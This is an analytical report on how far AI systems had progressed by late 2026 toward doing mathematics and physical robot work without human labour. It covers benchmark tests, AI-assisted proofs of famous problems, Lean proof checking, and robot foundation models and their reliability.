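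The first AI solution came in March 2026, when two people obtained one from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve the problem at least some of the time. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it was not notable enough. It has also removed two others because their checking programs were too likely to miss a correct solution.

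Deciding who solved a problem has been harder than checking the solution. In August 2026, according to the log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a team using AI solved a problem about an algebraic object called the Mathieu group M23. One member thought the human and AI reasoning were practically impossible to separate, and Epoch AI credited the humans. The next day it provisionally credited AI with the 668-row grid, which an Anthropic researcher had attributed to three people and Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that AI had not solved by itself but that people probably would not have solved without it. These shared solutions are weaker evidence that AI can do mathematics without human labour than Astra's results on the Erdős problems, where nobody helped during the attempt.

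### First Proof

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians took another approach in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They released ten questions that they had solved in their own research but not yet published, and posted the answers in encrypted form for about a week. Each answer was a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most of the results were lemmas, smaller results on which a larger theorem depends, and many would not have been important enough to publish alone.

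Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of the proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct, as did about six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, although experts disagreed about one of the six. Anyone could take part, and the organisers did not enforce rules on human help or formally grade the answers, so these results don't show how much the systems did alone.

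The organisers fixed both problems in a second round, and *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. They ran four publicly available systems themselves, with no human help after the start, and 30 experts judged the proofs without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On a problem about random processes, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. On a geometry problem, no system made substantial progress.

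One of the ten problems came from Richard Schwartz, who had worked out how short a paper Möbius band can be. A strip of paper can be joined end to end with a half twist only if it is more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. That question had been open for almost 50 years, and Schwartz spent about four years on it, off and on. For First Proof he posed a variant about surfaces made of distorted triangles. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve it fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Two of the three never cited his paper, and one followed it line by line in places and reused its labels.

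The systems generally did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature. They tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hard ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the result they needed. Their failure to credit earlier work would be misconduct in a published paper, but an AI population with no people around would have little reason to care about it. The skipped steps matter more, because such a population would have to find its own mistakes.

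Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. One attempt at all ten problems with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, which called the same model many times, cost $4,799.

### Choosing and stating the problem

In all of these tests, people choose the problem, state it precisely and decide what counts as success. Each of those steps can be a large part of the work.

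*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent mathematics papers. The models had up to three attempts at each conjecture, and a typical attempt cost less than two dollars. They produced 70 proposed counterexamples and 55 proposed proofs. This rate is far higher than Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems, partly because few people had spent long on most of these conjectures and partly because the standard was lower. AI reviewers accepted 84% of the solutions, but no mathematician verified them.

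Some of the counterexamples worked only because the conjecture omitted a condition, probably because it seemed too obvious to mention. One such counterexample was a network with a single point. A mathematician would usually see that this missed the intended meaning and repair the statement. Some of the models' answers suggested repairs, so the models may have detected the problem too, but the answers still presented the trivial case as a refutation. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose in advance the version of each ambiguous problem that best captured its spirit.

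Choosing what to work on may be harder still. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes, only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about such shapes and Richard Hamilton had invented a way to describe how they change. First Proof tests only the last stage, after somebody has supplied the question and the framework. In June 2026, its organisers had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems could come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions. In July 2026, Epoch AI judged in *About FrontierMath* that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques rather than developed new theory.

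How much this matters for self-sufficiency depends on what kind of judgment the missing steps require. An AI population would need to notice that something had gone wrong, for instance that a chip factory was producing more faulty chips than last month, turn that into a question it could answer, and recognise when it had the answer. It would not need a mathematician's sense of which theorems are beautiful. Keeping the factory running would at least give it a goal to judge its questions by, which is mostly missing in pure mathematics. But it would still have to formulate the precise problem itself, and an AI could score highly on these benchmarks and still be bad at that.

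## Open mathematical problems solved in 2026

The benchmark tests capped how much an AI system could spend and allowed no human help during an attempt. AI companies have also worked on open problems without those limits, often with mathematicians taking part. Between September and November 2026, they announced solutions to some of the best-known problems in mathematics. These results are more impressive than a benchmark score, but it is harder to tell how much of the work people did.

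The summer's results were smaller. On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which systems of polynomial formulas have an inverse. On 1 August OpenAI reported solutions to ten long-open problems, at a computing cost of roughly $2,000 each. Collas (2026) points out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that OpenAI did not say how many attempts failed, so the figure may leave out most of what it spent.

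### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Forecasters use them to predict the weather, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow that obeys the equations could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put this question on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture.

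On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a breakdown of solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reports that the work began on 1 September, took roughly 10,000 agents about 88 hours and, according to OpenAI, cost millions of dollars. The agents' combined running time was about a century. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the proof as by far the most important an AI model had found, provided it survived further scrutiny.

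The logic of OpenAI's proof has held up so far. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community ran the code through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. The same article reports a debate about whether the proof answers the original question. One likely reason is that OpenAI solved what Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes as a "forced" version of the problem, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

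According to Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also been using it. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster said that they had found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. He alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the company's.

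Outsiders cannot easily settle this dispute. But The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the company turned its resources to Navier–Stokes after hearing that other mathematicians were exploring similar research. So even on OpenAI's account, human mathematicians helped to show which problem might be within reach, which is valuable to know when one attempt costs millions of dollars.

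OpenAI's researchers also helped during the run by passing key ideas from one team of agents to another. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared their role to that of a bumblebee carrying pollen. Another agent might be able to do this, though deciding which ideas are worth passing on takes some judgment. Measuring how much the researchers added would require a rerun without them.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper, produced with the help of AI, that claims a breakdown with no outside force. This would be more striking, because the fluid would reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it, but the claim is also less secure. Hindustan Times reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate, a record of computer calculations, which the two had not yet released.

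### OpenAI's October results

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes result, including many of the solutions to Erdős problems. OpenAI gave the number as 722, while Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, gives 719 without explaining the difference. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so the total counts claimed results, some of which may be wrong.

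Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three larger results that followed on 26 October. In one, OpenAI claimed a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture grew out of a puzzle about turning an infinitely thin needle while sweeping out as little area as possible, and mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions.

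Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of logic problem. Researchers had long assumed it was true, so a disproof would be surprising and would reopen questions about how quickly computers can do many other tasks. OpenAI published the model's output for both results so that experts could study them. As far as press reports show, neither has had the public checking that the Riemann proof later received, so it is safer to treat both as claims for now.

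The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The theory predicts experimental results extremely accurately, but mathematicians had not proved that it is consistent without simplifying approximations. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium problem. The second half, known as the mass gap, is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles.

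OpenAI said its model had proved the first half, but it kept the 1,147-page written proof private and asked five outside physicists to assess the result. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. According to Mint, they had checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the real problem. They published the Lean code but not the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". The mass gap remains open.

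The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone. It builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem required a lot of highly skilled work more than a new idea, and AI companies can now supply such work by running more agents. Witten sees no similar starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

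### The Riemann Hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any number *x*. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is roughly the claim that this estimate is never wrong by much more than √*x*. The precise claim is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of exactly one half. Almost nobody doubted it, and large parts of number theory depend on a more general version being true.

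On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with a generalised version for a family of related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than in ordinary mathematical prose. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge directed the work towards a simplified version of the problem that he already understood, and found that a chain of mathematical transformations could replace the calculus technique. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann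 Hypothesis?* (2026) gives Claude's answer as √*X*, where *X* sets how far along the number line the argument extends.

According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea of the proof is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements conflict. For example, the only whole number from 0 to 999 that is divisible by 1,000 is 0. The proof uses a far more elaborate conflict of this kind to limit how unevenly the primes can be spread.

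Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". He works for the company that makes Claude, so he has an interest in flattering it. But he is also admitting that he cannot explain his own most important result, and few mathematicians would admit that lightly.

On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, announced full confidence in the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo ran their own checks and found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems,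 and it also passed checking. At the end of the month, Root.cz said it knew of no documented serious error.

Alpöge has retracted one claim, that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called this a joke and apologised. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This casts no doubt on the proof, because the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

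### What a Lean check proves

Lean checks proofs with a small piece of code called the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from the basic axioms of logic. Like any software, the kernel can have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a flaw in Lean, since fixed, could make a bogus proof of a few lines appear to have passed. To guard against bugs, programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

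Even with a perfect kernel, more can go wrong. The Lean community judged the Riemann proof by four criteria, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out on his blog a week earlier:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the problem.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. The proof does not exploit a flaw in Lean.

Software can do nearly all the work for the last three. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the statement in Mathlib. Several kernels then accepted the proof. Two of these kernels have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. AI also did some of the labour. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his checks with Claude Code,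 Anthropic's programming agent. Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel still decided whether the proof passed, so Claude was not simply approving its own work.

The first criterion is different because no program can check whether a formal statement matches what people have in mind. The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof appeared, and experts in Lean and number theory had already carefully compared it with the original problem. For Yang–Mills, five physicists had to judge whether the formal statement matched the problem. A flawless proof can settle the wrong question, as when an OpenAI model used a single-point network to refute a conjecture whose wording omitted a condition.

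A Lean check of the code also doesn't verify the accompanying paper. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the proof in its paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the result is probably safe. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has confirmed only the one in the code, and nobody has formally checked the one in the paper.

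This problem may become more common, because Lean code now often appears before a readable explanation. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Buckmaster held back one result because he had not yet verified it in Lean.

Translating proofs into Lean used to take people years, and AI has largely removed that obstacle. Buzzard had a five-year grant to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. De Moura recalls that Buzzard laughed in April when somebody asked whether AI would help. By early September, Claude had translated the proof in 11 days, working largely on its own according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The code is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard compiled and checked it himself. He thinks it teaches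 mathematicians nothing new about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Automatic checking also helps explain why AI has improved so quickly in this field. During training, a system can attempt thousands of problems and learn which methods lead to right answers, without waiting for a person to mark each attempt.

### Who did the work

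The table compares the four results for which the division of labour matters most.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who steered | Who checked | Who understands the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI, after hearing of similar research | About 10,000 agents, with researchers passing ideas between teams | Lean, including checkers that outsiders built | Mathematicians were still trying to follow it in late October |
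| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI has said little | OpenAI has said little | Lean for the logic, five physicists for the statement | The five physicists do not claim to, fully |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Several Lean kernels, the Lean community, Sutherland and Rubinstein | Alpöge in part; no full human review by the end of November |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | The two mathematicians, with help from AI | Incomplete without the numerical certificate | A 79-page paper sets out the argument |

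The Riemann proof suggests that an AI system can continue an argument well past the point where its human partner can follow. It doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof alone, because Alpöge, an expert, chose the line of attack and found one of the main ideas. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence that AI can make progress on a hard problem without an expert guiding each step, because the researchers seem to have given their agents less detailed direction. However, those agents had an existing method to build on and far more computing power than any university could easily afford.

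In both cases people decided that the problem was worth solving, so even the most famous results of 2026 provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems can find good problems themselves. Choosing these problems took little originality, since the Clay Institute had advertised both for 26 years.

### Whether anyone has to understand the proofs

Many mathematicians think these results leave out the most important part of their work. Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University argues that theorems and proofs were always a by-product of mathematics, and that its real product is human understanding. In his view, people are still needed to choose which concepts are worth defining, to judge whether a formal statement says what its author meant, and to turn a correct proof into something others can build on. Buzzard made the related complaint at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were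 doing only one part of the job.

The Riemann proof made this disagreement public. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98% or 99% sure that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had "really wanted to know why it was true". Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, although he too regards understanding as the goal. He wrote that a proof and an understanding of it are now quite different things, and that work on the Riemann Hypothesis could begin.

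Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, worries that people will lose the benefit of solving problems themselves. He compares it to lifting weights at a gym, where the effort makes a person stronger and having a machine lift the weights defeats the purpose. This is a good reason for people to keep doing mathematics, but it isn't evidence that AI systems need them to.

An AI population that needed only true results could use a theorem as soon as Lean had accepted it, much as engineers use theorems whose proofs they have never read. Collas's argument does not rule this out, because by "understanding" he means human understanding, and he leaves open whether a machine could have its own. He says he knows of nothing that would stop an AI system from proposing its own definitions, though he thinks no system yet chooses them well.

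Knowing why a proof works helps a mathematician see where else the method might succeed, so the reply goes too far if it implies that understanding is optional. Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier results had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall". An AI population that collected millions of verified proofs without learning anything general from them would have to start almost from scratch on each new problem.

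There are early signs that AI can do some of this digestion. Sernau's team and Claude removed more than 99% of the lines from the Riemann proof within five days, which suggests that they could identify many of the essential steps. On 29 November the start-up Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider class of functions, before any human had fully reviewed the original proof. An outside check found that the extension's code compiles but assumes three results without proof. Somebody still has to confirm that these match the published theorems.

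Explaining the proof has gone more slowly. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but the version of 22 November still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Other guides, also written with a great deal of help from AI, run to more than a thousand pages. People took part in all of these projects, so none shows that AI systems can build up usable knowledge by themselves, although the projects do make it harder to argue that only people can.

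An AI population would also have to check its own formal statements. It might write each statement in several independent ways and prove that the versions agree, or derive consequences that it could test. Researchers have already verified by computer some of the Riemann proof's specific consequences for how the primes are distributed. These checks would catch many mistakes, but they would not help if every version left out the same condition.

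Proof is a less useful guide to truth outside mathematics. A theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations applies to a real cooling system only as far as the equations describe the fluid in its pipes, and Lean cannot check how well they do. Mathematicians and physicists do not expect real water to reach infinite speed just because the equations allow it. To find out whether a new coolant or substitute metal would work, an AI population would have to make and test it, which would require robots if there were no people.

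## Laboratory tests of robots

Most industrial robots repeat movements that engineers have programmed, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames. A robot like this would be little use for testing a substitute metal, because each experiment would need different movements. Robots that can handle unfamiliar tasks and objects are much harder to build. Most of the leading attempts now rely on robot foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many tasks and robots to turn camera images and instructions into movements.

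In July 2023, Google announced RT-2, an influential early example of a language model that could also interpret images and was trained to produce robot actions directly. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed researchers how much potential language models had. According to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, companies including Figure, Unitree, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence now use this kind of design.

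### From camera images to movement

Physical Intelligence is a start-up that raised $600 million in 2025, as The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025) notes. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one of its recent models in detail. Suppose somebody tells a two-armed robot to clean a kitchen. In its fullest set-up, the system works like this:

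1. A planning model breaks the instruction into short steps, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the robot's cameras should see once the step is done. The picture can show details that the words omit, such as how to grip the handle.
3. The main model takes in the step, the picture, the positions of the robot's joints and the images from up to four cameras, including some from the past few seconds.
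4. It produces a "chunk" of 50 small movement commands, which covers one second on most of the robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the model produces a new chunk from fresh images.

To produce a chunk, the model starts with random numbers and adjusts them in five rounds until they form a plausible movement. Engineers use this method because there are often several good ways to do a task. For example, a robot can reach past a cup on the left or the right, but the average of those two movements would knock the cup over.

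The main model runs on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and the image generator uses four more. This is far fewer than the ten thousand chips per robot that would make it very hard for an AI population to rebuild from salvaged hardware, though more capable models might need more computing power.

The model learns mainly by imitation. People steer robots through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded movements more probable, given the camera images. In symbols, the objective is to maximise the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *C*), where *a* is the next chunk of actions, *o* is the recent images and joint positions, and *C* is the instruction with any extra information.

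Imitation alone tends to reproduce the operators' mistakes and slowness, so companies add reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts a task many times and training favours the actions that led to success. Physical Intelligence published a method for this in November 2025 with its model π*0.6. The later π0.7 learned from recordings of that practice, including failures. People scored the recordings for quality from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. When π0.7 runs, its instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes.

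In a test on folding laundry, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model without these labels worse, but a model with them kept improving. Robots can therefore learn from their own clumsy attempts, which they can produce without human operators, though Physical Intelligence still needed people to grade those attempts.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, such as making espresso, folding laundry and building cardboard boxes. On these three it roughly matched earlier models that Physical Intelligence had tuned separately for each task. When the task is new, or the robot has never done it before, its success rate is typically between 60% and 80%.

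Ai and colleagues also tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill, and it followed them much more reliably than two earlier models did. It could also do some short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker or pressing the plunger of a coffee maker.

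Long, unfamiliar tasks were harder. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer can take the robot up to five minutes, and π0.7 failed when it was simply asked to do it. It could do such kitchen tasks when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained the planning model on these coaching sessions, and the model guided the robot about as well as the person had. Teaching a robot this way takes much less work than recording new movements, but it still requires someone who knows how to do the task.

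It is hard to know how new any of these tasks were. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data is so large that related skills may appear elsewhere in it under other names. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data reduced performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. The model's ability to improvise therefore seems to depend heavily on how many different things people have already shown it.

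In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks, 11 of which mainly involve handling objects. Picking varied items in a warehouse was the only one of those 11 that robots did commercially. In the laboratory, they also sorted packages, folded laundry and tidied a bedroom reasonably well. They were further behind on the other seven, including cooking, cleaning a kitchen and assembling furniture. Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks.

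The table gives some of the stronger results from their review and from Ai and colleagues.

| Test | What was new to the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna Robotics: more than 850 napkins folded in 24 hours | Very little; the items were simple and uniform | 99.4%, with no human help |
| Figure: packages sorted for one hour | No new package types | About 95%, according to the company |
| ByteDance: laces threaded through a shoe's eyelets | No new shoes | 83% |
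| Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics": a set of difficult household tasks | The tasks, though the company collected up to nine hours of data for most | 52% on average |
| π0.7: shirts folded with a heavier pair of arms | The combination; these arms had no laundry training | 80% |

The tasks differ too much in difficulty to rank the results, but only the napkin result is close to what a factory would want, and it comes from the most repetitive task. Even within laundry, Physical Intelligence has reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

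Many robot tests are also too small to measure reliability. If a robot succeeds in eight of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 97%. A tester would need around 300 attempts without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is above 99%. One of the larger experiments, by the Toyota Research Institute, used 1,800 attempts with real robots and 47,000 in simulation. It found that a broadly trained model, after some extra training, matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task.

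Companies also choose which of their own results to publish, so shared benchmarks are valuable. *RoboDojo* (2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones. PhAIL, another benchmark, runs different models on the same physical equipment and publishes a recording of every attempt. When PhAIL launched in March, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that the models were slower and less reliable than human operators. A presentation by PhAIL's developers, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), gives figures for April. The best of four openly available models picked up and placed objects at 5% of human throughput and needed human help about every four minutes on average. Nvidia's model, GR00T, lost 22 percentage points when something blocked a camera.

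Private models might do considerably better than those four, but customers still have to do some of the training. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October, and *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) told them to upload their own data and fine-tune a model for their application. In November the Chinese carmaker XPeng said that each new task usually takes hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and that robots often lose a skill when the room or the object changes. XPeng had a reason to emphasise this problem because it was promoting a model meant to reduce it, but its description fits the other evidence.

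### Hands or brain

Researchers disagree about whether hardware or software limits robots more. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that human touch is extremely sophisticated and that robots lack the sensors to record anything like it. The data for teaching robots human dexterity therefore doesn't exist yet, as Collier summarises his view in her conversation with Cotra and Lee.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes how robot hands fall short of human ones. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand it mentions has 17 sensors and another has 94. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, but a robot hand whose makers advertise it as the world's most advanced can carry only four kilograms.

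Cotra thinks the "brain" is the bigger bottleneck. If robots don't have good hands, she wants to know whether anybody could build a good hand for $100 million, or whether nobody has tried because it wouldn't be profitable. Others argue that a robot could use different sensors to make up for a poor sense of touch. Driverless cars, for example, have cameras that see less well than a human eye, so they also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

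Robots can do some delicate work without good hands. Every arm in the π0.7 experiments had a simple two-fingered gripper. The model received camera images and joint positions but no touch data, yet it peeled cucumbers and sliced courgettes. Rivière and Denain describe another Physical Intelligence robot that unlocked a door with a key. Benjie Holson, who proposed the challenge, calls this "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". But the robot took about five times as long as a person, and the company didn't show it opening any other door.

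Remote control is a better way to separate the two explanations, because if a person can do a job by steering the robot from a distance, the robot's body must be good enough for that job. A reader of Inference Magazine points out that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours, and remembers an old video of a remotely controlled robot tidying a messy house. Each successful demonstration that an operator records also shows that the hardware can do the task. If the model later fails at the same task on the same robot, the robot's hands can't be the whole explanation.

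This argument covers only the tasks that people choose to demonstrate. Companies have little reason to record operators failing at things the grippers can't do, so successful demonstrations may make the hardware look better than it is.

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with ten of their most experienced operators at folding a shirt with the heavier pair of arms, which neither the operators nor π0.7 had used for that task. Each operator had three attempts and no time to practise. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 80%. Thirty human attempts are too few to show that the two were equal, but the result is still impressive.

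This result supports Cotra's side less than it seems to. People rarely fail to fold a shirt with their own hands, so the arms, the controls or the lack of practice must have caused most of the operators' failures. If the arms were the main problem, a better model would not help much. Retesting the operators after a day of practice would show how much of the difficulty was unfamiliarity.

Other experiments kept the hardware the same and changed only the software or the instructions. In the Robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence also tested a model that could understand images and text but had no previous robot training. It failed every task, while the company's robot foundation model had an average success rate of 52%. Coaching π0.7 through an air-fryer task also left its grippers unchanged. Loki Robotics, which runs cleaning robots in offices and on campuses, says people had to take over remotely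 in many unusual situations. These cases suggest that better software could enable existing robots to do much more.

General progress in AI may not supply that software automatically. According to IT之家's *小鹏联合北大、港大等发布 GroundingPI 预训练模型，感知模块综合跑分超过 GPT-6 Astra*, XPeng compared its model with GPT-6 Astra on 34 perception tests, many of which involve locating things in an image. XPeng's model, which has only about 4 billion parameters, scored 73.7 and Astra scored 71.5. The difference is small and XPeng ran the comparison itself, but Astra's lead in mathematics evidently did not give it a comparable lead in seeing where things are.

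Brooks's point about data is harder to answer because it links the two explanations. A robot brain may be weak at fine work because no robot hand has recorded what such work feels like. Several companies are betting that video of people will be enough. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video, or roughly 170 years of waking life. Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year, partly on paying people to film their chores. Koetsier (2026) reports that Figure's robots' success at chores rose sixfold after a month.

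A sixfold rise means little without a starting point, since it could be from 10% to 60% or from 1% to 6%. More importantly, video shows where hands go but not how hard they press. If models trained on video learned fine assembly, that would be good evidence against Brooks's view. Folding laundry is a weaker test because cloth tolerates imprecise handling.

Lee's main worry about the body is how long it lasts. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A robot might run for an hour or two on a battery, and it would not be economically viable if a motor in its elbow wore out every week. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines, such as by adding bigger knobs. That seems right for a new factory, but an AI population that inherited today's equipment would have to use the existing knobs.

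Cotra is probably right about tasks that operators can already do by remote control, which include a lot of ordinary lifting, sorting and tidying. There is much less evidence for this view on tasks such as repairing a pump or aligning a part inside a cramped machine. The most informative experiment would be to give skilled technicians remote control of today's robots and see which of their usual jobs they could finish.

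### What would count as solving robotics

Robotics would be solved, in the sense of no longer needing human labour, if robots could do new physical tasks in unfamiliar places as reliably as skilled workers, without new human demonstrations, and could repair themselves and each other. They could still use manuals, old recordings and their own practice, since none of these requires new human labour.

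Speed is not part of this definition. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work. At a tenth of human speed, it does two hours' worth, so an AI population would need about four robots to replace one person on an eight-hour shift. That would be expensive but would not make independence impossible.

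Reliability matters more because errors add up over a long job. Suppose a repair has 20 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A robot that gets each step right 80% of the time would finish about 1% of its repairs. At 99% per step it would finish 82%, and at 99.9% it would finish 98%. Real jobs are often more forgiving, because a robot that drops a screw can pick it up again. Reliability therefore also depends on noticing mistakes and correcting them before they do damage. Figure's robot recovered from most of its difficulties while sorting packages.

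People currently provide much of that correction. A robot that needs help every four minutes needs it 300 times in a 20-hour day. Without people, other robots would have to provide that help, and they would sometimes need help too.

Designers can make a robot's job easier by making its surroundings predictable, which is a large part of why warehouse robots work. Rivière and Denain's interviews with roboticists suggest that some warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable. An AI population could make its new factories predictable too, but doing the same for a mine, a construction site or a power line after a storm would be much harder.

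None of the 14 tasks in their review is a repair. The closest are connecting the cables inside a desktop computer and assembling IKEA furniture. When the review came out in February 2026, no robot had attempted the full computer task, although some had plugged rigid connectors into easily accessible ports. The best furniture robot could hold one type of plank in place while a person put in the screws.

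Repair is usually harder than assembly, because somebody has to work out what is wrong, and the parts may be bent, dirty or stuck. Even the laboratories with the most capable robots leave this work to people. In their paper, Ai and colleagues thank the operators who collected their data and the technicians who maintained and repaired their robots.

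## Robots at work in factories

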